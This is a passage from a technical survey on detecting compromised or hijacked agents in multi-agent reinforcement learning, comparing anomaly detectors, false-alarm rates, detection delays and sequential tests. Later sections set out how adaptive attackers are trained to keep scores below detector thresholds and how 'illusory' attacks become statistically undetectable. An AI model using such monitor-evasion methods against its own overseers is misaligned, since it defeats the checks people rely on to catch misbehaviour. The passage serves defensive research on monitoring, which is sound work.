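PEDM, however, did better than DEEDEE in some of the tests that Haider and colleagues designed. On Reacher, PEDM reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 in four of the five severe disturbances, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. Three of those four disturbances altered the agent's actions, which makes them the closest of these tests to a hijacking. On Pusher, DEEDEE did better than PEDM against the same three kinds of disturbance, so the evidence doesn't favour either detector overall.

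All of these AUCs may be too high, because they come from comparing steps after a disturbance began with earlier steps of the same episode, and many scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) instead compares each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed run. In its lunar-landing task, this lowered PEDM's AUC from 0.935 to 0.874. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so nearly all of its apparent success came from the drift. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.720. PEDM did best on average, but simpler detectors did better on five of the nine disturbances.

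The same three researchers, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, followed this with a larger comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main results cover noisy sensors, sensors that drop out, sudden shifts in the readings and stuck actuators.

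Their own detector, ACTI, has two small networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state to the current one. The detector takes the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two networks assign to what happened,

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t),$$

measures how far this is from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The idea came from physics, where comparing a process with its time reversal shows how irreversible it is.

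| Detector | Mean AUC | Scoring time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 2.9 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 18,439 |
| One forward network | 0.911 | 0.6 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 222 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 1.7 |

One ordinary network scored within 0.006 of PEDM and ran about 350 times as fast. It also did clearly better than disagreement among several networks, which again suggests that prediction error is the more useful signal.

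Irreversibility did not explain ACTI's success. A version with only the forward network had about the same AUC and raised alarms two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. The biggest measured gain came from averaging scores over time. At a medium level of disturbance, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each step alone added 0.040 to the AUC, about as much as ACTI's lead over PEDM. Designers may therefore gain more by combining one model's scores over time than by adding copies of the model.

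These studies test faults and unusual conditions in single-agent tasks. The disturbances weren't designed to harm a team or avoid an alarm, and faults such as a stuck actuator aren't timed for a decisive moment. The results are useful for comparing ways of building detectors, but they are weak evidence of how well any of the detectors would catch an attacker.

### Fusing behaviour with communication

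Murimi built BARD-MARL to find compromised agents among traffic lights that have learned to communicate. It combines evidence about each agent's behaviour with evidence about its communication links.

The behavioural evidence comes from a "policy graph". The k-means algorithm first sorts all the agents' observations into eight groups of similar traffic conditions. Each combination of a group and an action becomes a node, and an arrow joins two nodes when the agent moves from one to the other in consecutive steps. The graph for a junction stuck on one light setting has at most eight nodes, while the graph for a healthy junction usually has more. The detector summarises each graph by its size, density and other properties, then adds statistics such as the agent's average reward and how often it chose its most common action.

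The communication evidence uses the probability $q_{ij}^t$ that agent $i$'s network opens a link to neighbour $j$ at step $t$. The detector measures how far these probabilities are from $\lambda = 0.2$, the value that the communication system treats as its starting assumption:

$$k_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j}\left[q_{ij}^t\ln\frac{q_{ij}^t}{\lambda}+(1-q_{ij}^t)\ln\frac{1-q_{ij}^t}{1-\lambda}\right].$$

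A link with a probability of 0.2 adds nothing, and one with 0.8 adds 0.83. The rest of the communication evidence is the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities.

Murimi tried two ways of combining the evidence. The first runs the policy-graph features through an Isolation Forest, rescales the resulting score and $k_i$ to between 0 and 1, and averages the two. The second gives all the features to a single Isolation Forest.

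In the four attacks used to test the detector, the attacker kept a junction on one setting, made several junctions use the same setting, inverted the queue information that a junction received, or added random noise to that information. Each figure below is the AUC averaged over tests with 10%, 20% and 30% of the agents compromised.

| Evidence | Inverted queues | Random noise | Fixed setting | Coordinated setting | Mean |
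|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25 agents** | | | | | |
| Policy graph only | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.584 | 0.602 | 0.579 |
| Communication only | 0.719 | 0.538 | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.467 |
| Average of two scores | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| One forest for everything | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| **100 agents** | | | | | |
| Policy graph only | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.701 |
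| Communication only | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 | 0.340 |
| Average of two scores | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 | 0.566 |
| One forest for everything | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 | 0.727 |

The single forest had the best average of the four, with a mean AUC of 0.581 for 25 agents and 0.727 for 100. Its highest AUC was 0.982, which it reached against both the fixed and the coordinated setting when 10% of 100 agents were compromised. It was near chance against random noise in both grids and only slightly better against inverted queues in the larger grid. A simple check for unusual observations did better on those two attacks with 100 agents, scoring 0.607 and 0.628.

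An AUC well below 0.5 means that a score tends to rank compromised agents as less suspicious than healthy ones. With 100 agents, the communication score did this for every attack. Reversing the score wouldn't be safe, because with 25 agents it correctly ranked compromised agents as more suspicious for inverted queues but not for fixed settings. This inconsistency explains why averaging the scores worked so unevenly. An Isolation Forest flags agents that differ from the rest in either direction, so it works without a preset suspicious direction.

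The forest may also have made little use of the communication evidence, because it picks features at random when it splits the data and only three of the 20 or so features concern communication.

Murimi gave the detector the true fraction of compromised agents, which makes the flagging look better than it would in practice. It doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the ranking. Even with this help, the detector's F1 scores in its best cases, with ten compromised junctions among 100, were 0.76 and 0.78, so on average about two of the ten junctions it flagged were healthy.

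### Comparing an ensemble with its best member

An ensemble is worth the extra computation only if it does better than its best member. Few of these studies test this directly. Lischke and colleagues did not test the parts of their LSTM ensemble separately, and Haider and colleagues compared a single network with five in only one plot, for one disturbance of HalfCheetah.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, compared one recurrent network with an ensemble of five in seven simulated control tasks, averaging the five networks' prediction errors. The ensemble did better in every task when predicting one step ahead, with AUC gains of 0.028 to 0.075. Drawing more than eight samples from each network brought no clear benefit, so the gain probably came from having several networks and not just more samples. However, they did not compare the ensemble with the best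 of its five networks.

Murimi tested each kind of evidence alone. Adding communication evidence to the policy graph raised the mean AUC by only 0.002 with 25 agents and 0.026 with 100. Mittag and colleagues also tried combining ACTI with a measure of how unusual each state-action pair was. The combined detector scored 0.957, compared with 0.958 for ACTI alone and 0.862 for the added measure alone.

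DEEDEE's two statistics complemented each other better. In the 24 tests with time-correlated noise, using both beat using the better one alone in 17 and tied with it in the other seven, though the gain was only 0.01 in nine of those 17.

The largest gain came from an ensemble that cleans up falsified observations instead of raising an alarm. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) applied three filters to the observations of a simulated self-driving car. One filter adds random noise, and the other two rebuild the observation from patterns learned in normal driving. The car acts on the average of the three results. On a motorway, it earned a mean reward of 30.63 without an attack and 5.87 under attack. The best single filter raised the reward under attack to 7.15, and all three together raised it to 18.38.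 Mohan and colleagues tested only one simple attack, which was not adapted to the filters.

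## False alarms and the time it takes to detect an attack

An operator deciding whether to use a detector needs to know how many of its alarms will be real and how soon after an attack starts they will come. Recall and AUC don't measure either of these.

Suppose an attacker strikes in one episode out of 1,000, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate per episode. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 999 of the 99,900 normal episodes, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real.

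In general, if $q$ is the share of cases that are attacked, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate, then precision is

$$P=\frac{qR}{qR+(1-q)F}.$$

Raising recall to 100% in this example would leave precision at 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 50%. Reaching 90% precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.011%, or one false alarm in about 9,000 normal episodes.

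The KTH tests are too small to confirm rates this low. Even if a detector raises no false alarms in 500 normal episodes, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean a precision of 14% in this example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a false alarm.

The detector in the example has an AUC of at least 0.98, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Two detectors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks as more suspicious than any normal episode and scores the other 10% no differently from normal episodes. Detector B scores all attacks no differently from the most suspicious 10% of normal episodes. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 90% of attacks and B catches 1%.

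### Axelsson's argument from computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the base-rate argument about systems that detect computer break-ins. Its example is a small hypothetical installation that produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day. Each break-in affects ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is part of an attack.

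With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 normal records, two thirds of the alarms would be real. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 normal records, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be, and he doubted that existing methods could make it low enough.

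He also expected a person who receives mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, even when there is time to investigate each one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who exploits this by triggering false alarms so that operators respond slowly to a real one. In its hypothetical example, 20 agents each raise four to six borderline alerts an hour, for a total of 80 to 120.

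### How often the LSTM ensemble may flag normal steps

Lischke and colleagues reported precision and recall for their LSTM ensemble but no false positive rates. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

$$F=R\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

If the share of attacked steps in each test equalled the attack rate, the ensemble flagged the following shares of normal steps:

| Attack rate | Navigation, white-box | Navigation, black-box | Deception, white-box | Deception, black-box | StarCraft, white-box | StarCraft, black-box |
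|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 52% | 73% | 67% | 47% | 12% |
| 50% | 13% | 53% | 8% | 65% | 4% | 63% |
| 75% | 38% | 67% | 42% | 69% | 26% | 56% |

These figures are only as accurate as the assumption behind them. Lischke and colleagues do not give the mix of their test data, and the assumption can't be exactly right because the precision is below 100% at a 100% attack rate. The jumps between rows also suggest that the tests differed in other ways.

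If attacked steps made up only 10% of the test data at the lowest attack rate, the white-box figure would fall from 47% to 16% for navigation and from 73% to 24% for deception. If they made up 5%, the figures would be 7% and 12%. Even 7% is high for an alarm that can go off at any step, because if the errors were independent, 86% of healthy 25-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm.

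However, some of these false alarms may have occurred on normal steps in the middle of an attack. An operator who investigated one would still find a compromised agent. The results don't separate these alarms from those raised while the whole team was healthy, which are the ones that waste an operator's time.

### Thresholds, windows and delay

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence, but this gives the attacker more time. CUSUM adds up deviations from the normal score and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the textbook case of independent observations, doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay but squares the average time between false alarms. The tradeoff is less favorable when errors persist from one step to the next.

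The length of the window also matters for a detector that averages its scores. In the earlier example with five actions, a healthy agent averages −0.62 per step and an attacker who acts at random averages −1.71.

The table below shows three window lengths, with each threshold set so that about 1% of healthy averages fall below it. The attack begins when the window is full of normal steps. The figures are approximate and calculated as if steps were independent.

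| Window | Threshold | Attacked steps before the expected average crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −1.34 | 7 |
| 25 steps | −1.06 | 10 |
| 100 steps | −0.83 | 20 |

The long window is slower because normal steps dilute the attack, but it can detect weaker attacks. If an attack lowered the average only to −1, the expected average would never cross the first two thresholds but would cross the third after about 56 steps.

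Kazari and colleagues measured this effect for their 2023 detector in the ten-unit StarCraft battle, at a false positive rate of 1%. With short windows, they had to set a low threshold, which delayed detection.

### Measured delays

In the same StarCraft battle, the 2023 detector caught both the reward-minimising attack and the falsified observations in under 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero. When the attacks began at a random point in the first half of the episode, detection took at most about 20 steps. The longest episodes last 150 steps, so detection at that speed usually leaves time to respond. Detection took a larger share of the episode in Tag, which lasts only 25 steps.

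The 2025 detector for continuous actions was faster. Kazari and colleagues report that it detected the most harmful attacks in under five steps at a very low false positive rate, and almost immediately in Multiwalker.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In 2023, the researchers counted a missed attack as if the detector had caught it at the end of the episode. In 2025, they averaged only over the attacks that the detector caught. If a detector catches half of all attacks after three steps and misses the other half, and each attack lasts for a full 25-step episode, the average delay is 14 steps by the 2023 definition and three by the 2025 definition. The difference is small for attacks that the detector nearly always catches. Slight changes to an agent's actions often escaped detection, so for these attacks a short delay by the 2025 definition would be weak evidence of fast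 detection.

Even a delay of five steps may be too long for some attacks. Wolfpack attacks on StarCraft teams, for example, last only four steps at a time. A detector that needed five steps of evidence would raise its alarm after the first burst had ended, or might not raise one at all.

### A high AUC with almost no detections

To set the threshold for their single-agent detectors, Nasvytis and colleagues ran CUSUM on held-out normal episodes, recorded the highest total in each and chose a value that 1% of these totals exceeded. An operator could do the same for a team, because the method needs no examples of attacks.

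They applied this rule to PEDM, the ensemble of five networks, and to their own detector, DEXTER. Three severe disturbances gave these results:

| Task and disturbance | AUC, PEDM | Delay, PEDM | AUC, DEXTER | Delay, DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, constant shift in actions | 1.0 | 1.1 steps | 0.71 | 52.8 steps |
| Reacher, constant shift in actions | 0.98 | 192.3 steps | 0.66 | 65.6 steps |
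| Reacher, external force | 0.98 | 200.8 steps | 0.69 | 55.2 steps |

The researchers counted a missed disturbance as a delay equal to the maximum episode length, about 200 steps. In the last row, PEDM therefore missed nearly every disturbance despite an AUC of 0.98. This may be because the AUC compares single steps, while the alarm depends on a running total. If scores run high in a few normal episodes, the total can grow very large, and if the threshold is set high enough to avoid those false alarms, the total may not reach it during a real disturbance.

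DEXTER's shorter delays are not clearly a success either. It took between 42 and 54 steps to flag each of the ten minor disturbances in the two tasks, and often took longer to flag the severe version. Such similar delays could mean that many alarms had little to do with the disturbance. The printed algorithm also makes false alarms more likely than the 1% target. It stops the running total from falling below zero in use but not when setting the threshold, so totals in use can climb higher than those in the calibration data. Nasvytis and colleagues do not report the actual false positive rate.

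### When a healthy agent looks compromised

A healthy agent may behave unusually for many harmless reasons, such as broken equipment, a situation that was rare in training, an updated policy or a change in its teammates.

Faults are the best studied of these, though researchers usually treat them as something to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues, for example, mention a malfunctioning robot joint. Murimi calls both faulty and attacker-controlled agents "Byzantine", and one of the tests adds random noise to a junction's sensors, as a fault might. An alarm about a broken sensor is useful, but the operator needs to send a technician rather than a security team, and none of these detectors distinguishes faults from attacks.

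Murimi also says that a detector must not mistake ordinary variation in traffic for an attack. The experiments included runs with no compromised junctions, but only to show how well the traffic system worked. These runs don't count towards the AUC, which needs both healthy and compromised agents. The detector flags a fixed share of the junctions, so if an operator assumed that a tenth of 25 junctions were compromised, the detector would flag two or three even when all were healthy.

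The KTH studies measure false alarms in attack-free episodes, but only with the same task, frozen policies and teammates as in the training data. They did not test what happens when a healthy agent receives a new policy or a different model of robot joins the team. The networks would probably predict such an agent poorly until someone retrained them.

One response is to update the detector's model of normal behaviour over time. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares each agent's internal activations with an average taken from normal agents, and keeps updating that average with activations from agents it has just judged normal. This allows for gradual, harmless change, but a compromised agent that escapes detection also enters the average and can slowly make its own behaviour look normal. The method limits this by giving each update only partial weight.

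### Monitoring without a fixed end

A false positive rate per episode is of limited use for a system that runs all year, such as a traffic network, which may not have episodes at all. A 1% rate gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 healthy episodes if errors are independent.

Designers of CUSUM tests usually control the average time until a false alarm instead. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that a test can meet this requirement even if it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and that its false alarms can be spread very unevenly over time. For example, a test that raised a false alarm at step 1 in half of all runs and at step 1,999 in the other half would have an average time to false alarm of 1,000 steps.

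*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It uses e-values, which are numbers that are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1 while behaviour is normal. An e-value is like the factor by which a bet against normal behaviour multiplies a gambler's money.

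If the monitor knows an agent's normal policy $\pi$ and has a suspected alternative $\pi^{(1)}$, the factor at step $t$ is

$$E_t=\frac{\pi^{(1)}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The gambler starts with 1 and multiplies it by this factor at every step. In the five-action example, with an attacker who acts at random as the alternative, the factors are:

| Action | Normal probability | Probability under attack | Factor |
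|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Up | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Nothing | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.22 |
| Right | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| Down | 0.03 | 0.20 | 6.67 |

If the agent does nothing, then goes right, left and down, the gambler has about 19. A healthy agent usually goes left, so the money shrinks on most steps, though the expected factor by which it changes at each step is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches a threshold $b$ is at most $1/b$. To keep the chance of any false alarm among $n$ agents to at most $\alpha$, the monitor sets $b=n/\alpha$. For three agents and a limit of 1%, the threshold is 300.

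The guarantee holds for the whole run, no matter how long it lasts or how often the operator checks the result. It also holds when the agents' false alarms are correlated.

### What the guarantee costs

The expected delay is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the suspected and normal policies. In the example, the gambler's money reaches 300 after about 10 attacked steps, and Gauthier and colleagues proved an upper limit of 13.

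That limit assumes the agent deviates from the start. During normal operation the gambler's money shrinks, and after 100 steps it would typically be so low that a random attacker would need about 98 steps to raise it to 300. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero, but this removes the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm.

*E-detectors* (2022) describes a compromise in which the monitor starts a new bet at every step, with starting stakes that add up to no more than 1. This keeps the guarantee, but later bets have smaller stakes and take longer to grow large enough to trigger an alarm, so the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the attack's starting time. With one reasonable choice of stakes, the delay in the example would be about 27 steps for an attack that begins after 100 normal steps and about 35 for one that begins after 1,000.

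Attacks that change behaviour only a little take much longer to detect. Gauthier and colleagues tested agents that mixed their normal policy with a different one in two grid games, one based on football and the other on predators chasing prey. The delay grew with the inverse square of the share of deviant behaviour, so halving the share made detection take about four times as long. In the predator game, this held even when the monitor was not given the share and had to allow for several possible values.

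### What the test assumes about normal play

Gauthier and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the agents' normal policy. It tests whether a group is in a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could expect to earn more by changing strategy alone. This version instead requires the monitor to know what each player would have earned from every other action. Its guarantee also assumes that the players draw their actions from the same distribution in every round, independently of earlier rounds, which isn't true of agents that react to recent events.

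In a two-player game with two actions per player, the researchers allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, and 3 of 300 normal runs raised one over 4,000 rounds. Larger bets increased the false alarm rate to 15%, still within the limit. Detecting one weak deviation took about 775 rounds with a 10% limit on false alarms and 911 with a 5% limit. Halving the limit increased detection time by only 18%, but both delays are far longer than any episode in the KTH experiments.

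This version can also point to the wrong agents. In a 20-player game of rock-paper-scissors, five players played rock too often. The test mostly flagged the other 15, because they could have earned more by playing paper. It had correctly found that the group was out of equilibrium, but an operator who removed the flagged players would have removed mostly healthy ones.

The policy-based version is closer to the problem of a hijacked teammate, but it requires the exact probability of every normal action in the current state. A teammate in the KTH design has only a neural network's estimate based on its own partial view. If the healthy agent in the example went down 6% of the time instead of 3%, and left 59% of the time instead of 62%, the expected factor would be 1.19 and the guarantee would no longer hold. Most healthy runs would still lose money in that case, so a small error need not cause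 many false alarms, but a larger change in behavior could. If an update made a healthy agent choose its actions at random, for example to explore, the test would flag it as quickly as it flags the attacker.

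## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the attackers described so far ignored the possibility of detection. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and plans the attack to avoid an alarm. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested adaptive attacks on feature squeezing, a defence for image classifiers. Feature squeezing runs the classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, then flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers who ignored the defence. The adaptive attacks evaded it with every image tried.

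Kazari and colleagues argued in 2023 that a detector that performs well against an attacker with perfect knowledge of it should also perform well against one who knows less. By this argument, testing against a fully informed attacker is useful even though few real attackers would have that much access. The argument holds only if the attacker in the test is close to the strongest possible one.

### KTH's worst-case test

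The attacker in the 2023 test controls one agent, has access to the teammates' predictions and knows their alarm thresholds. The aim is to lower the team's total reward as far as possible while keeping the agent's expected normality score at or above every teammate's threshold:

$$\min_{\pi^{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c^i_t]\ge\beta^i\ \text{ for every teammate } i \text{ and step } t.$$

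Here $\pi^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's policy, $R_t$ is the team's reward, $c^i_t$ is the average score that teammate $i$ has computed over its window, and $\beta^i$ is that teammate's threshold. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. Kazari and colleagues call an attack that meets the condition "expectedly undetectable".

This problem is intractable because the condition applies at every step and each average depends on earlier steps. The researchers therefore replaced it with one condition per teammate:

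$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}z^i_t\Big]\ge\beta^i,$$

where $z^i_t$ is the score for a single step. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the scores over the whole run.

The new condition is easier to meet. Suppose the threshold is −1.2, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and an agent scores −0.62 on average for 100 steps and −1.71 from then on. Its weighted average is −1.02, so it passes, although any short window after the change would average −1.71 and fail.

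Any attack that meets the original condition also meets the relaxed one. If every window averages at least $\beta^i$, so does the run from the start up to any step, because it can be cut into windows. The weighted average over the whole run is a mixture of these running averages, so it can't be below $\beta^i$ either. Because the relaxed problem allows all the original attacks and some others, its best attack does at least as much damage as the original's. If a defender solved the relaxed problem exactly and found that the best attack reduced the team's reward by 20%, no expectedly undetectable attack could reduce it by more.

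The bound applies to an attack's expected score, not its chance of triggering an alarm. Suppose an attack scores −1.1 in 80% of episodes and −5 in the other 20%. Its expected score is −1.88, which is below an alarm threshold of −1.2, so the bound doesn't cover it even though it escapes detection in 80% of episodes. An attack whose expected score equals the threshold will still often trigger an alarm, because actual scores vary around the expected one.

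A learned attacker can also fall short of the bound. In theory, one can solve the relaxed problem by penalising low scores and adjusting the penalty until the condition holds. This requires bounded scores, normal behaviour that clears the threshold by some margin, and a learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalty. Deep reinforcement learning can't guarantee the last of these. If a trained attacker does little damage, the detector may be strong or the training may have gone badly, so only an exact solution gives a guarantee.

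### What stealth cost the attacker in 2023

Kazari and colleagues trained several attackers, each with a different weight $\lambda$ on avoiding low scores. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary reward-minimising attacker.

In both StarCraft battles and Tag, attackers who were harder to detect also did less damage. To keep its scores high, the captured agent had to act much as it would have without an attack, which gave the team a better chance of succeeding.

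A small weight did little to help the attacker. In the ten-unit StarCraft battle, the detector caught an attacker with an average weight of 0.015 in under 10 steps, with a false positive rate close to zero. With a weight of 0.025, the score hardly dropped when the attack began. The detector caught this attacker faster when the attack began at a random later point. Scores are highest at the start of an episode, so a late attack probably begins closer to the threshold.

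Level-based foraging was the exception, because an adaptive attacker did full damage there and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time at a fixed false positive rate. This weakness was not apparent from the detector's AUC of 0.979 against the reward-minimising attacker.

### Two adaptive attackers per task in 2025

For the continuous-action detector, Kazari and colleagues gave the attacker access to the teammates' normality scores and penalised it for each score's distance from the normal mean. They penalised deviations in both directions because the two-sided CUSUM also flags an agent that is too predictable. They reported two attackers per task, trained with different penalty weights.

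The table uses the paper's average rewards to compare the damage with that done by the reward-minimising attacker. "Intervals" is the 2023 detector adapted to continuous actions.

| Task | Adaptive attacker | Reward lost | Share of the reward-minimising attacker's damage | AUC, Gaussian | AUC, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | First | 84.2 | 89% | 0.929 | 0.818 |
| | Second | 76.9 | 81% | 0.954 | 0.788 |
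| Tag | First | 36.7 | 99% | 0.988 | 0.964 |
| | Second | 32.6 | 88% | 0.968 | 0.944 |
| World Comm | First | 9.8 | 90% | 0.992 | 0.754 |
| | Second | 7.5 | 69% | 0.912 | 0.707 |
| Pistonball | First | 133.1 | 91% | 0.907 | 0.711 |
| | Second | 89.3 | 61% | 0.876 | 0.658 |

The Gaussian detector's AUC stayed between 0.876 and 0.992 against attackers who knew the detector, compared with at least 0.993 against the reward-minimising attacker. The AUC was lowest in Pistonball, where the attacker still did 61% of the maximum damage.

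These attackers were far from the worst case, however. In Tag, an attacker who acted at random and knew nothing about the detector did slightly more damage than the second adaptive attacker (33.7 points against 32.6) and was harder to detect (an AUC of 0.843 against 0.968). In World Comm, random actions did nearly as much damage as the second adaptive attacker (7.2 points against 7.5) and were much harder to detect (0.677 against 0.912). In Multiwalker, the second adaptive attacker did less damage than the first and was easier to detect.

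The penalty may be part of the reason, because it doesn't match what the detector measures. If the Gaussian prediction is right, a healthy walker's score differs from the normal mean by about 1.1 per step on average. These deviations mostly cancel out in CUSUM, which also tolerates a small steady deviation. But the penalty counted every deviation, so training pushed the attacker to be steadier than a healthy agent, which probably reduced the damage it did.

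Two penalty weights per task are also too few to trace the trade-off between damage and detectability. A weak spot like the one in foraging could lie between or beyond the reported weights.

In both years, the detector stayed fixed while the attacker practised against it for 20,000 episodes. This favours the attacker, who in reality might get far less practice or face a detector that the defender has since retrained. It also means the tests cover only one round of a contest in which each side could respond to the other.

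An attack can be hard to detect even if it wasn't trained to evade the detector. The 2023 KTH detector's F1 scores against Chen and colleagues' observation attack were only 0.36 to 0.71 across eight tasks, the lowest for any attack in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues defined a stealthy attack as one that preserves the team's reward, but a behaviour detector might still catch such an attack.

### Detection as a game

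*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) analyses what happens when the attacker and the detector both choose their best strategy. It uses a simpler setting in which a mediator, such as a route-planning service, recommends an action to each player in every round. At some point an attacker starts manipulating the recommendations to lower one player's earnings. That player sees only its own earnings and must decide when to raise an alarm. The game is zero-sum, so the player's loss is the attacker's gain.

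Let $\pi$ be the normal distribution of outcomes and $\tau$ the distribution under attack, with $u_\pi$ and $u_\tau$ the player's average earnings under each. If false alarms are very costly, the expected loss before detection is roughly

$$(u_\pi-u_\tau)\,\frac{\ln C}{\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a false alarm. The first factor is the loss per round, and the fraction is the detection delay.

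The most damaging attack for a given divergence gives an outcome with earnings $u$ a probability proportional to $\pi(u)e^{-\theta u}$, where a larger $\theta$ means a stronger attack. This makes poor outcomes more common but never produces one that couldn't occur normally. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán proved that the loss per round divided by the divergence falls as $\theta$ rises, so a gentler attack does more total damage before an alarm.

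Suppose a player normally earns a reward of 1 in 90% of rounds and 0 in the rest, and the detector averages a million rounds between false alarms. The detection delay is then about $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8, divided by the divergence.

| Rounds with earnings under attack | Loss per round | Divergence | Rounds until detection | Total loss before detection | Loss in the first 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
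| 50% | 0.40 | 0.511 | 27 | 11 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.0444 | 311 | 31 | 2.5 |
| 89% | 0.01 | 0.00054 | 25,590 | 256 | 0.25 |

The mildest attack does the most damage in the long run but almost none over 25 rounds, the length of an episode in Tag. In short episodes, an attacker gains most from an aggressive attack. A system that runs all year, such as a traffic network, is more at risk from a small deviation that lasts for months. Tests with short episodes can't reveal that kind of damage.

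The researchers developed a generalised CUSUM test for a player who doesn't know how strong the attack will be. They proved that the test is optimal in the limit as the penalty for false alarms becomes very large. They also found that it effectively limited the player's loss in a routing game on a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network.

The theory doesn't yet cover a hijacked teammate, because the attacker in its model corrupts the mediator's signal, not a player. The model's rounds are also independent, and the players' actions don't affect later rounds. The researchers call the work a first step towards the general multi-agent problem, for which they know of no analytical solution.

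### Behaviour that no test can distinguish

If an attack does not change the probability distribution of everything a detector observes, the detector can do no better than guess. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies such attacks on a single agent whose observations the attacker can falsify.

In their simplest example, the agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, observes its state and chooses an action. Without an attack, it earns 1 on average. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then observes A twice as often as it should, which reveals the attack over repeated runs.

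A "perfect illusory attack" always reports the wrong state when the agent is in A, but only half the time when it is in B. The agent then observes B with probability

$$\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac23,$$

exactly as often as normal. It earns 1/6 on average, so perfect stealth costs the attacker little in this case.

An attacker can also accept a small risk of detection by keeping the divergence between normal and attacked observations below a limit $\varepsilon$. This limits every possible detector. If $F$ is its false positive rate and $R$ is its recall, then

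$$F\ln\frac{F}{R}+(1-F)\ln\frac{1-F}{1-R}\le\varepsilon.$$

At a false positive rate of 3%, recall can be at most about 6% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, 17% if it is 0.1 and 69% if it is 1. This limit applies to everything the detector has observed so far, and divergence adds up over time. An attack that adds 0.01 per step reaches 1 after 100 steps, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden for longer has to deviate less at each step.

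Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned versions of these illusory attacks in four simulated control tasks. The agent used a detector that combined the PEDM ensemble by Haider and colleagues with CUSUM, set to a false positive rate of 3%. The detector caught conventional attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Conventional attacks did more damage if nobody responded to alarms. In episodes without an alarm, the illusory attacks did the most damage on average.

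The attacker had considerable advantages, since it knew how the environment worked and the researchers adjusted $\varepsilon$ to the detector's sensitivity in each task. They also showed videos of two tasks to ten people, who readily spotted the conventional attacks but found illusory attacks about as suspicious as normal behaviour. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Teammates can detect an attack that its victim cannot. Under the perfect illusory attack in the example, the agent chooses the wrong action two thirds of the time, and a teammate who can see the true state would soon notice.

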